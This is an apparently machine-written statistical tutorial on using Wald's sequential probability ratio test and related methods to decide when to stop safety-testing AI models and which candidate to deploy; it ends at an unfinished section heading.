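# Sequential likelihood-ratio tests for deciding when to stop evaluating and choose the safer AI model

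## Why a fixed number of test prompts wastes samples or misleads

In a sequential statistical test, researchers assess the evidence as results arrive and stop once it is strong enough, instead of fixing the number of observations in advance. The method grew out of weapons testing in the Second World War, and medical statisticians later adapted it to clinical trials. It also suits the evaluation of AI models, where results arrive one at a time and evaluators have to decide when they have enough.

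Suppose a team is choosing one of three candidate AI models for a public chat service. It draws prompts at random from a large pool of harmful requests and sends them to each candidate. A judge, which may be a person, a program or another language model, grades each response as safe or unsafe. An unsafe response is a failure, and a candidate's failure rate, p, is the probability that it fails on a prompt drawn at random from the pool. The team will deploy only a model with a failure rate below 2%, and it wants the safest of those. Grades arrive steadily, and each one costs money. The team must decide when to stop testing and which model to deploy.

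The customary plan fixes a number beforehand, say 1,000 prompts per candidate, and reads the result at the end.

### What a test decides, and its two errors

A team can only estimate the true failure rate, p. Nine failures in 1,000 prompts give an estimate of 0.9%, and another 1,000 prompts would give a slightly different one. A test therefore compares two claims. The null hypothesis is the claim that the evidence must refute before the team acts, here that the model's failure rate is 2% or more. The alternative hypothesis is the claim that the evidence may establish, here that the rate is below 2%.

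The team can reject a true null, which means passing an unsafe model, or keep a false null, which means turning away a model that was safe enough. α and β, respectively, are the probabilities of these errors that the team is willing to allow. Both are long-run rates. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* quotes the statistician Abraham Wald as saying that if one repeats the procedure many times while the null is true, the share of wrong verdicts comes close to α. An α of 5% therefore limits the share of unsafe models that pass to about 5%, but it doesn't mean that a model which has passed has a 5% chance of being unsafe.

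With 1,000 prompts and α at 5%, the team may pass a candidate that fails at most 12 times. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 2% would pass a little under 4% of the time, and allowing a thirteenth failure would raise that chance above 5%. The chance of wrongly rejecting a candidate depends on its true failure rate. A model with a rate of 1% fails more than 12 times in about one run out of five, while a model at 0.5% almost never does.

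A candidate with a 20% failure rate reaches its thirteenth failure at prompt 65 on average. It can no longer pass, but the plan still calls for about 935 more prompts. The plan also wastes samples on a very safe candidate, though fewer. If the candidate gives 400 responses without a failure, which a model with a 2% failure rate would do only about three times in 10,000, the plan still requires another 600 prompts.

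A smaller fixed number of prompts saves money but can mislead. A model that fails 2% of the time gets through 50 prompts without a failure in 36% of runs, so even 50 clean responses cannot reject, at the 5% level, the null hypothesis that the failure rate is at least 2%. The right number of prompts depends on the failure rate, which the team does not know.

### The likelihood ratio

"The failure rate is 2% or more" is a composite hypothesis, because it covers a whole range of rates. A simple hypothesis names one exact probability distribution, such as "the failure rate is 2%". Two simple hypotheses permit a direct comparison: compute the probability of the observed results under each and divide one by the other. The quotient is the likelihood ratio. For k failures in n prompts, with 0.5% as the alternative and 2% as the null, it is

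(0.005 / 0.02)^k × (0.995 / 0.98)^(n − k).

Each safe response multiplies the ratio by about 1.015. Each failure divides it by four, which cancels the gain from about 91 safe responses. After 300 prompts and one failure, the ratio is 23, meaning these results are 23 times as probable if the model's failure rate is 0.5% as they are if it is 2%. Analysts usually work with the logarithm of the ratio, because then each result adds or subtracts a fixed amount from a running total.

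Multiplying in this way is valid only if the results are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Results are independent if, once the failure rate is known, one result doesn't help predict the next. They are identically distributed if each has the same probability of failure. Prompts drawn at random from a large pool and sent in separate conversations to a model that does not change come close to meeting both conditions.

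### Repeating a 5% test until it succeeds

An evaluator might try to avoid the waste of a fixed number by running the ordinary 5% test after every response and stopping as soon as the result is significant. People do much the same without calling it a method. Pocock's *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978) surveyed 40 cancer trials. The organisers of 34 had specified the number of patients in advance, but 33 analysed the results while the trial was running, and of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

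If the team keeps sampling and retesting after a failure, its chance of passing an unsafe model can rise above 5%. In the team's example, passing a candidate whose failure rate is exactly 2% is an error. The 5% test can first pass this candidate at prompt 149, and only if it has not failed once, which has a probability of 4.9%. Otherwise, the team keeps sampling and tests again at prompt 236, where one failure is allowed, and at prompt 313, where two are allowed. The second test adds 2.6 percentage points to the probability of passing the candidate, and the third adds another 1.8. By prompt 313, the team has passed the unsafe model with probability 9.3%, although each test, taken alone, errs at most 5% of the time.

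Repeated testing raises the chance of at least one false positive, because the false positives don't always occur in the same runs. Szucs (2016), in *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N*, simulated a million data sets with no real effect, testing each at six observations and again after each added observation. At every sample size, about 5% of the data sets gave a false positive, but not always the same ones. The share that had given at least one passed 10% by the tenth observation and 15% by the sixteenth.

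The classic calculation is in a 1969 paper by Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and Beverley Charles Rowe, *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reproduces some of their figures for a two-sided 5% test after every observation. Their binomial case uses a true rate of one half, which also applies when two equally safe models get the same prompts and we count only the prompts on which exactly one of them fails. Pocock gives the corresponding error for normally distributed measurements tested at equally spaced intervals.

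| Number of 5% tests | True error, normal measurements (Pocock) | True error, fair coin (Armitage and colleagues, in Ludbrook) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | – |
| 5 | 14% | – |
| 10 | 19% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 25% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37% | 22.7% |
| 1,000 | 53% | – |

The coin column starts low because counts change in whole steps. Even five matching tosses are not significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level, so the first few looks cannot produce a false positive. Low failure rates delay the risk for longer, which is why the candidate above could not wrongly pass before prompt 149. The error rate still rises with later looks. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) reran the coin calculation by simulation, also obtained 22.7% at 100 observations, and reached 26% at 150.

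These figures are lower than they would be if each test used separate data. Szucs computes that ten tests on ten separate data sets would give at least one false positive 40% of the time. Successive looks at one growing data set share most of their data, so a second look often gives the same result as the first.

With no limit on sampling, however, the chance of error tends to 1. If the sample at each look is a hundred times as large as the one before, the old results make up only 1% of the data, and the verdict depends almost wholly on new ones. Each look then carries close to a fresh 5% chance of error, and with enough looks, one will eventually produce an error. The exact result is the law of the iterated logarithm. The gap between the observed count and its expected value, measured in standard errors, returns infinitely often to nearly √(2 ln ln n), which grows beyond any fixed threshold.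 Error Statistics' *Who is allowed to cheat?* (2013) quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who concluded that anyone prepared to go on sampling can be sure of rejecting a true null.

Good also thought the danger of certain error was more theoretical than practical. In a comment reproduced by Science 2.0, he wrote that the iterated logarithm grows "with fabulous slowness", so being reasonably sure of seeing a deviation of three standard errors would take billions of years of sampling. His point is fair for certainty and for strict thresholds, but the danger is practical at the 5% level, where the threshold is 1.96 standard errors and ten looks at the data already raise the false-positive rate to 19%.

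### Partial remedies

One repair keeps the ordinary test but uses a stricter threshold at each look. For an overall error of 5%, Pocock's table requires a significance level of 1.58% at each of five looks, or 1.06% at each of ten. McPherson had published nearly the same figure, 1.07% for ten looks, in a 1974 note. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) credits that note with bringing the problem to clinicians. In 10,000 simulated trials without any effect, *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a chapter of an online textbook, finds 19% false positives over ten uncorrected looks and 5% with the stricter threshold. The correction increases the largest sample the trial might need, in one of the chapter's examples from 168 patients to 220. The team must also set the number of looks beforehand, because the 5% no longer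 holds if it plans ten looks and takes an eleventh at the same threshold.

Pocock preferred a few planned looks at the data to continuous testing because of conditions in cancer wards, where responses took weeks or months to appear, patients could not sensibly enter in matched pairs, and staff were too busy to watch the data constantly. Little of this applies to an automated evaluation, where the same prompt can go to two models, an automated judge can grade the responses in seconds, and a program can update the statistic after each one. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026), which applies sequential tests to model evaluation, says that the repeated checks take some computation but that the savings in evaluation time and samples often outweigh it.

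Stopping when the estimate settles can also mislead, because a low estimate can be steady and wrong. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) sends each prompt to a model many times and finds that the estimated failure probability changes little after roughly 20 to 50 samples per prompt. It proposes sampling only until the estimates converge to a chosen tolerance. This is a sensible way to decide how many samples an estimate needs, but a weak rule for passing a model. If a model fails on a given prompt 2% of the time, 30 samples contain no failures in 55% of runs, and the estimate stays at zero throughout. The team needs a rule that limits the probability of a wrong decision, which waiting for a stable estimate does not do.

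### The wartime origin of sequential analysis

The first such rule with a general theory came from the Statistical Research Group, a team of statisticians at Columbia University who worked for the American war effort. Milton Friedman, then a member, later described the problem in terms close to the present one, in a passage that QuantEcon reprints. The Navy fires two projectile designs in pairs and scores which does better, and the standard advice is to fix the number of firings in advance, at perhaps 1,000. Captain Garret L. Schuyler objected to W. Allen Wallis, the group's director of research, that a seasoned ordnance officer would often see after a few hundred rounds that the rest were pointless. (*A Review of Sequential Analysis*, by Wojton, Medlin and colleagues (2020), describes Schuyler's problem as one of anti-aircraft fire against dive bombers.) Wallis and Friedman saw that a test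 built to stop early might beat the best fixed-sample test, but they doubted that they could work out the mathematics, so they took the idea to Abraham Wald. By Wallis's account, quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020), Wald was unenthusiastic. He telephoned the next day to say that the idea was logical but that such tests would probably be less powerful than existing ones. The day after, he called again to say that they were more powerful and that he knew how to construct them. Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) in 1943. It continues sampling until the likelihood ratio leaves a fixed interval. Its forerunners included a 1929 inspection scheme by Harold Dodge and Harry Romig that took a second sample from a batch only in borderline cases. The government kept Wald's results secret for a time, and they were published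 openly in June 1945 as his *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*.

### Two assumptions

Wald's test in its basic form requires the team to name one failure rate for the null and one for the alternative, and the strength of the evidence depends on that choice. One failure in 300 prompts gives a ratio of 23 when the alternative is 0.5%, but only 10 when it is 1%. The British statistician George Barnard, whom Wojton and colleagues quote, held in 1946 that wrong guesses in planning a sequential experiment cause extra work but leave the results valid. This is true for α if the null stays at 2%, but not for β, because a team that plans for a 0.5% model and meets a 1% model will turn it away more often than it intended.

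The basic test also assumes that results are independent and identically distributed. Three hundred safe responses to unrelated prompts give a likelihood ratio of 95 in favour of the 0.5% unsafe-response rate over the 2% rate. If the 300 prompts are 30 requests in ten wordings each, and the model responds the same way to all ten wordings of a request, the correct ratio is about 1.6.

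## Turning "safer" into hypotheses that a test can decide

The team has to restate "choose the safest model" as claims about failure rates before it can compute a likelihood ratio. The phrase covers three questions, and each needs its own test.

| Question | Null hypothesis | Error to limit |
|---|---|---|
| Is this candidate's failure rate below a limit? | The rate is at or above the limit | Passing a model that is not safe enough |
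| Is candidate A safer than candidate B? | A fails at least as often as B | Preferring the less safe model |
| Which of K candidates is safest? | No single null, because the team compares all K | Choosing a candidate clearly worse than the safest |

Suppose the limit is a 5% failure rate and three candidates have true rates of 6%, 8% and 11%. A flawless comparison picks the 6% model, which is still above the limit. If the rates were 1%, 3% and 4%, a flawless check against the limit would pass all three and give the team no reason to prefer the 1% model. To find the safest acceptable model, the team needs both a limit and a comparison.

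Ranking and selection, a field of operations research, deals with choosing among simulated systems. *Feasibility Determination for Subjective Probability Constraints* (2026) lists selecting the best system and comparing systems with a standard as separate problems in this field. It also describes procedures that check every system against the constraints before choosing the best of those that meet them. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, take the same two steps when choosing settings for a trained model. For each setting, they test the null hypothesis that its risk exceeds the limit. The settings for which they reject the null form a certified set, from which the user picks. Their guarantee covers only whether risk stays within the limit, so the chosen setting need not be the best one.

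Comparing two models usually takes more data than testing one against a fixed limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model that fails 1% of the time and another that fails half as often. Detecting the difference with 80% probability takes about 3,679 prompts per model, whereas 299 prompts without a failure are enough to show that one model's rate is below 1%. However, a model with a rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a failure. To give that model an 80% chance of passing, the limit test needs about 2,000 prompts, still far fewer than the 7,358 that the comparison takes across both models.

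Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also hide a gradual rise in risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers measure risk against different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. They warn that absolute risk can then rise undetected. For example, if each release may fail up to one percentage point more often than the last, a series that starts with a 2% failure rate can reach 7% after five releases, even though every release passes its test.

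### The prompts and the failures that count

A model's failure rate is defined for a particular population of prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across a broader population of similar questions. The team has to say which it means. If it draws prompts at random from a list of 400, its conclusion covers only those 400. Kaur points out that a clean result on one population puts no upper bound on the failure rate in another unless a further assumption links the two.

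The team also has to say whether it is counting prompts or responses. Kaur gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that on four prompts, or 1.2%, the model gave at least one response more harmful than a standard refusal. Users receive individual responses, however, and the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%, depending on how many of the five responses to each of those four prompts were harmful. The grading rules also matter, since a stricter judge who flags borderline responses will find a higher failure rate in the same model. A 5% limit has no definite meaning until the team has fixed the population, the unit and the grading rules.

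Counting every failure equally ignores severity. Suppose candidate A gives mildly unsafe responses 4% of the time and candidate B gives severely unsafe ones 1% of the time. By a plain count, B is safer. If mild failures have a weight of 0.1 and severe ones a weight of 1, A scores 0.4% and B scores 1%, so A is safer. Weighting replaces yes-or-no results with losses between 0 and 1, so the team would need a test that handles them, such as those Farzaneh and Simeone describe. A weighted total also lets a drop in mild failures offset a rise in severe ones. A simpler plan is to set separate limits, perhaps 5% for failures of any kind and a much lower one for severe failures, although very rare failures are hard to test for.

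### Why the null is "not safe enough"

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model is reliable enough to certify, with the null hypothesis that its failure rate is at or above the limit. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) likewise uses the null hypothesis that a driver-assistance system performs worse than acceptable.

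The choice of null hypothesis determines what happens when data are scarce. Suppose the null is that the failure rate is at most 5%, and the team deploys a model unless the test rejects this null at the 5% level. With ten prompts, the test rejects only if the model fails at least three times, so the team would deploy a model with a 20% failure rate in 68% of runs. If the null is instead that the failure rate is at least 5%, no model can pass on ten prompts, and even a model that never fails needs 59 prompts to pass.

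Evaluators who look for dangerous capabilities and find none face the same problem. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi define absence as a success rate below a threshold on the dangerous task, and they require the evidence to establish it. They find that several widely cited evaluations reporting no such capability lacked the statistical power to support the thresholds implied by their policy claims.

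### A limit of 5% and an alternative of 2%

The claims "5% or more" and "below 5%" meet at the limit, and no test on a finite sample can make both errors rare there. A model's chance of passing changes smoothly with its failure rate, so if a model at 5% passes at most 5% of the time, a model at 4.99% passes hardly more often. The team will reject the second model about 95% of the time even though its rate is below the limit. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020) gives the general form of this argument and credits the remedy to Bechhofer, who in 1954 introduced the smallest difference worth detecting. Smaller differences fall in an indifference zone, where either decision is acceptable.

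Suppose the team now tests its candidates on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. It expects more failures here than on ordinary harmful requests and sets these terms:

- The null hypothesis is a failure rate of 5% or more.
- The alternative hypothesis is a failure rate of 2% or less.
- α is 5%, so a model at 5% or above passes at most 5% of the time.
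- β is 10%, so the team turns away a model at 2% or below at most 10% of the time.

The indifference zone runs from 2% to 5%. Both hypotheses are composite, but Wald's test uses only these two endpoints. A model's chance of passing falls as its failure rate rises, so error limits that hold at the endpoints also hold outside the zone.

The whole zone has to lie on the safe side of the limit. Betschinske and colleagues criticise an earlier proposal for testing driver-assistance systems for breaking this rule by setting one hypothesis at the acceptable rate and the other at a worse one. The team's equivalent would be testing 5% against 8%. A model at 6% would fall inside the zone, and the team could often pass it without exceeding either error limit.

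If a candidate's true rate is 3%, neither passing it nor turning it away counts as an error, because 3% is below the 5% limit and the team's commitment to pass models covers only rates of 2% or less. α and β guarantee only that this candidate passes with a probability between 5% and 90%. A pass is evidence against a rate of 5% or more, but it doesn't show that the rate is 2% or less. Likewise, failing to pass doesn't show that the rate is 5% or more.

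A team that wants to pass 3% models reliably can raise the alternative to 3%, but it will need more data. With the same α and β, a fixed-sample test takes a little over 300 prompts to tell 5% from 2%, about 830 to tell 5% from 3%, and about 3,700 to tell 5% from 4%. Sequential tests also need more data when the hypotheses are closer together. Betschinske and colleagues show that the required test distance grows without limit as the two hypotheses approach each other.

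### What each error costs

α and β should reflect the costs of the two errors. Kaur's rule is to deploy a model only if the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1/L, where L is the cost of deploying an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. In the example, a model at 2% passes at least 90% of the time and a model at 5% at most 5% of the time, so a pass is at least 18 times as likely from the safer one. If the team initially thinks the two rates equally likely, the odds after a pass are at most 1 to 18 that the model is the unsafe one. This justifies deployment if L is 18 or less. Kaur also considers a regulator for whom L is 100. With β still at 10%, that regulator would need an α of 0.9%.

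Both L and the initial odds are matters of judgement, so the rule can't determine α by itself, but it shows that the customary 5% implies a view about how bad each kind of error is. A stricter α may require fewer extra prompts than a team expects. Lowering it from 5% to 1% raises the number of failure-free prompts needed to reject a 5% failure rate from 59 to 90. Delay also reduces safety if the model already in service fails more often than the candidate.

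### A minimum level of usefulness

A model that refuses every request never fails, so it would meet any limit on failures and could not lose a comparison based on safety alone. The team therefore also needs to measure usefulness. XSTest, an existing test set, includes 250 harmless prompts for measuring how often a model refuses without good reason. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a study of AI agents that hand work to one another, pairs its main safety measure with a usefulness measure. The first counts decisions that break at least one of the original requirements and the second counts decisions that meet all of them, so an agent that never decides anything scores zero on both.

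The team can state its usefulness floor as a second null hypothesis and deploy a model only if both nulls are rejected. The second null might be that the model answers fewer than 90% of legitimate requests helpfully. The team can keep α at 5% for each test, because a model that is unsafe or falls below the usefulness floor still has to pass the test meant to catch that failing. But a good model can fail either test, so if β is 10% for each, the team may turn away up to 20% of good models.

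The team must also decide which measure to use for the final choice. *Indifference-Zone Relaxation Procedures for Finding Feasible Systems* (2025) describes the general problem as finding the best system on a primary measure among those that satisfy limits on secondary ones. Suppose candidate A fails 1% of the time and answers 91% of legitimate requests, while candidate B fails 3% of the time and answers 97%. Both meet the 5% limit and the 90% floor. Ranking them by requests answered would select B, so a team that wants the safer model should rank them by failure rate and choose A.

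### Runs that end without a decision

The team has to decide beforehand what to do if a run uses up its budget before the evidence is strong enough. In a test against a limit, the team must not deploy a model if the test is undecided. If it deployed some undecided models on a hunch, its chance of passing an unsafe one could exceed α. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) includes such a rule in its preregistered plan. The researchers examine about 700,000 samples for new types of unwanted behaviour. If no confirmed type appears ten times or more, they conclude, under stated assumptions, that none is more common than about 1 in 35,000. Otherwise, they do not draw that conclusion.

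An undecided comparison does less harm if both candidates have already met the limit, because the team can take the cheaper one. If the team must choose one of K candidates, the usual guarantee applies only when the best candidate leads the runner-up by at least the width of the indifference zone, as *Asymptotic Validity of the Bayes-Inspired Indifference Zone Procedure* (2015) explains.

### Who sets the limit, and when

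Ziosi and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures at one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The range between these two figures resembles an indifference zone, except that risks within it should be reduced further wherever reasonably practicable.

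AI developers mostly set their own risk limits. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to specifying their own criteria for acceptable risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of 0% for consulting the public or regulators about such criteria. In a survey cited by *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 51–78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that acceptable failure rates need a public decision, which no major jurisdiction has made.

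The argument for outside control is strongest for the limit and α, because they determine how much risk the public bears. The developer can reasonably choose the alternative and β, since these mainly affect the length of the test and the chance that a good model fails it. An outside body would also have to specify the prompts and grading rules, or a developer could meet the limit by choosing easier prompts. The limit should also include a safety margin, which the EU code requires to allow for uncertainties such as weak testing. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave this margin out.

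A team should make all these choices before it sees the data. After seeing the results, it can find a limit that almost any model meets, or define failure in a way that excludes the observed failures. Even the choice of alternative hypothesis can change the verdict. After 57 safe responses in a row, the likelihood ratio against a 5% failure rate is 5.9 if the alternative is 2%, but 18.6 if the alternative is zero.

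## Testing one model when both failure rates are specified

The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) needs four numbers. In the jailbreak example, the team chose a null failure rate of 5%, an alternative failure rate of 2%, an α of 5% and a β of 10%.

1. Set a running total to zero.
2. Send the model a fresh prompt drawn at random, and grade the response.
3. Add the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for that response. A failure adds ln(0.02/0.05) = −0.916, and a safe response adds ln(0.98/0.95) = +0.0311.
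4. If the total has reached the upper threshold, stop and pass the model. If it has fallen to the lower threshold, stop and turn the model away. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Wald set the upper threshold at ln((1 − β)/α) and the lower one at ln(β/(1 − α)). Here they are 2.89 and −2.25. One failure offsets about 29 safe responses. The total depends only on the numbers of prompts and failures so far, so the team can write out the whole rule before it starts.

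| Failures so far | Turn away if the latest failure came by prompt | Pass on reaching prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 93 |
| 1 | – | 124 |
| 2 | – | 154 |
| 3 | 19 | 185 |
| 4 | 49 | 215 |
| 5 | 79 | 246 |
| 6 | 110 | 276 |

A model that never fails passes at prompt 93. One that fails at prompts 40 and 70 and not again passes at prompt 154.

### How the thresholds limit the errors

Consider any sequence of graded responses that ends in a pass. At that point the likelihood ratio is at least A, the exponential of the upper threshold (here 18). The sequence is therefore at least A times as probable from a 2% model as from a 5% model. Adding up all the sequences that end in a pass gives

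P(pass, if the rate is 5%) ≤ P(pass, if the rate is 2%) / A.

Statisticians call this step a change of measure, because it obtains a probability under one hypothesis by reweighting probabilities under the other. Sequences that end with the model turned away have a likelihood ratio of at most B, the exponential of the lower threshold, so

P(turn away, if the rate is 2%) ≤ B × P(turn away, if the rate is 5%).

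If α′ and β′ are the test's actual error rates, the two inequalities become α′ ≤ (1 − β′)/A and β′ ≤ B(1 − α′). Wald treated them as equalities and solved for A and B to get his thresholds.

The argument covers sequences of any length, so the team can check the total after each response without the increase in error rate that repeating the 5% test would cause.

Wald's thresholds are approximate. They ensure that α′ and β′ add up to no more than α + β, here 15%, but either one may slightly exceed its limit. In the example, α′ could be as high as 5.6% and β′ as high as 10.5%. A team that needs both limits to hold strictly can set A to 1/α and B to β. Since 1 − β′ cannot exceed 1, α′ is then at most α. With A at 20, a model that never fails passes after 97 responses instead of 93.

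### Overshoot

The inequalities would be equalities if the total always landed exactly on a threshold. Usually it goes a little past, and the excess is called the overshoot. The test passes a model only after a safe response, which moves the total by just 0.031, so the overshoot is tiny. It rejects a model only after a failure, which moves the total by 0.916, so the overshoot can be nearly that large.

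The actual error rates therefore differ from the planned ones mainly in β. Adding up the probabilities of all possible runs gives an α′ of about 5.1% and a β′ of about 7.5%. The test rejects fewer models with a 2% failure rate than the team allowed for, and passes slightly more with a 5% failure rate. Setting A to 20 lowers α′ to about 4.6% but requires about eight more prompts, on average, for a model with a 2% failure rate.

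When both kinds of step are large, both error rates fall below their targets. Stepanov and Novikov (2026), in *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime*, simulated an SPRT on normally distributed measurements with Wald's thresholds for 5% errors and found error rates of about 3.8%. Such measurements can produce steps of any size, so the size of the overshoot is not obvious in advance. A 1970 inequality by the statistician Gary Lorden limits the average overshoot. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, give this limit as the mean square of the steps towards the threshold (counting the others as zero) divided by the mean step.

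### How many prompts the test takes

The number of prompts, N, varies from run to run. Its average follows from Wald's identity, which states that the average final total equals the average number of prompts times the average step. The identity holds because the team decides whether to send another prompt using only earlier results, which do not help predict the next step, so the average step is the same for every prompt the team sends.

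For a model that fails 2% of the time, the average step is 0.02 × (−0.916) + 0.98 × 0.0311 = 0.0121. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the 2% distribution from the 5% one, the average rate at which evidence accumulates. If we ignore overshoot, the final total is 2.89 in 90% of runs and −2.25 in the other 10%, or 2.38 on average. Dividing 2.38 by the unrounded step gives an average test length of about 196 prompts. For a model that fails 5% of the time, the average step is −0.0163 and the average final total is −1.99, so the test takes about 123 prompts on average.

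A fixed-size test with the same α and β needs about 322 prompts by the normal approximation:

n ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 1.282 × √(0.02 × 0.98)) / 0.03]².

The exact binomial figure is 311 prompts, and a model passes if it fails at most nine of them. Counting exactly also raises the SPRT's averages, from 196 to about 205 prompts and from 123 to about 141, because overshoot lengthens the runs, most of all for models that the team rejects. These averages are 34% and 55% below 311.

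| True failure rate | Chance of passing | Average number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 93 |
| 1% | 99.6% | 133 |
| 2% | 92.5% | 205 |
| 3.3% | 47% | 260 |
| 5% | 5.1% | 141 |
| 10% | under 0.1% | 41 |

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, among all tests whose two error rates are no higher than the SPRT's, the SPRT needs the fewest prompts on average at both specified failure rates, the null and the alternative. One procedure is rarely best under both hypotheses, since a test could easily save prompts under one by using more under the other.

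The theorem requires both hypotheses to be simple and the results to be i.i.d. under each. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) explains that the proof fails without i.i.d. results. Tze Leung Lai showed in 1981 that the SPRT can still come close to the smallest possible average sample size in that case when the allowed error probabilities are very small, provided that the log-likelihood ratio per observation converges quickly enough. The theorem covers only the average sample size at the two specified failure rates, so it does not limit how long a single test can run or apply to a model whose true rate is 3%.

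### When the true rate is neither 2% nor 5%

A real model won't fail at exactly 5% or 2%, but the error limits also hold for every rate above 5% and every rate below 2%. We can simulate a model with failure rate p by giving each prompt a random number between 0 and 1 and counting a failure whenever the number is below p. With the same numbers, a 7% model fails on every prompt where a 5% model fails, and on some others, so its running total is never higher than the 5% model's. Whenever the 7% model passes, the 5% model has therefore already passed or passes at the same prompt, so the 7% model's chance of passing is no greater.

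This argument works because the likelihood ratio falls as the number of failures rises, a property called a monotone likelihood ratio. The two specified rates are therefore the hardest cases on either side of the indifference zone.

A poor guess at the alternative therefore wastes prompts but does not weaken the limit on unsafe passes. A model that never fails needs 93 responses to pass when the alternative is 2%, but only 57 when it is 0.01%. With the 0.01% alternative, however, a single failure subtracts 6.2 from the total and ends the run, so a model has to get through all 57 prompts without one. A model with a 2% failure rate does that in only 32% of runs. By choosing 2%, the team needs 36 more responses from a model that never fails, but it can pass good models that sometimes fail.

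### Showing that a dangerous capability is absent

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi focus mainly on models far below the limit, and they count successes at a dangerous task where this report counts failures. They develop an exact fixed-size test and an SPRT with the same error limits. They report that the SPRT cuts the average number of trials by up to 40% for a model that lacks the capability.

The jailbreak example gives a similar saving for a 2% model, 39% by the approximate formulas and 34% by exact calculation. The saving against the 311-prompt test grows if "absent" means a lower true rate, reaching 57% at 1% and 70% at zero. But that test is the right comparison only for a team that wants to pass models that sometimes fail. A team that expects no successes could run a fixed test of 59 trials and pass the model only if none succeeds. With the strict threshold of 1/α and an alternative near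 zero, the SPRT also needs 59 trials without a success, so it saves nothing on a model without the capability, although it stops sooner on a model that has it.

Evaluators usually check several capabilities, and each test adds another chance of wrongly declaring a capability absent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi therefore include two corrections. The simpler one, the Bonferroni correction, divides α by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities, each test gets an α of 0.5%, and a model with no successes needs 168 trials per capability instead of 93, if the other settings stay as in the jailbreak example. The Simes correction considers all the results together and is less strict, but its guarantee depends on how the tests are related. A team that acts only if every capability is declared absent can leave α undivided, as with the separate tests of safety and usefulness.

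Sequential testing shortens an evaluation, but it cannot make a small one sufficient for a rare behaviour. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi criticised published evaluations for being too small in this sense. Kaur calculates that a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would get through all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, without a failure 59% of the time, and through all 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, a similar collection, 73% of the time. Because Kaur assumes the failure rate, these percentages reflect the size of each set and not the quality of its prompts. An SPRT of 0.1% against 0.05%, with the team's α and β, would need 5,777 safe responses in a row to pass a model. That is more than twice the number of prompts in the largest of the eight suites Kaur reviewed.

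### Models between the two rates

The SPRT is slowest on models inside the indifference zone. At a true failure rate of about 3.3%, the losses from failures balance the gains from safe responses, so the average step is zero and the total reaches a threshold only through random variation. Wald's identity would require dividing by zero here, so the average number of prompts comes from a companion identity, which equates the average squared final total with the average number of prompts times the variance of a step. Without overshoot, the average squared final total is 2.89 × 2.25 ≈ 6.51 and the variance is 0.0285, which gives about 228 prompts. Overshoot raises this to about 260.

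The average is still below 311, but individual runs can last far longer, and no number of prompts guarantees that they will end. The test uses the most prompts on models for which the team has said either decision is acceptable.

Stricter error limits make this worse. *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem* (Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov, 2021) calculates exact sample sizes for tests of a 5% rate against 15%, with equal α and β. The table gives its figures for a true rate of 8% to 9%.

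| α and β | Fixed-size test | SPRT, average | SPRT, exceeded in 1% of runs | Kiefer–Weiss test, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93 | 72 | 269 | 65 |
| 1% | 181 | 173 | 660 | 134 |
| 0.1% | 322 | 388 | 1,502 | 246 |

When α and β are both 0.1%, the SPRT can take more prompts on average than a fixed-size test. In the jailbreak example, it would average about 1,675 prompts at the failure rate where it takes longest, even ignoring overshoot, while a fixed-size test would need about 1,360.

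The last column comes from a problem that Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss posed in 1957. They asked for the test that meets the same two error limits and minimizes the largest average sample size across all possible failure rates. Novikov and colleagues solve this numerically by setting a maximum number of prompts and working backwards from the last one, comparing the loss from stopping at each prompt with the expected loss from continuing. In the 5% case, the resulting test never uses more than 182 prompts.

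### Lorden's 2-SPRT

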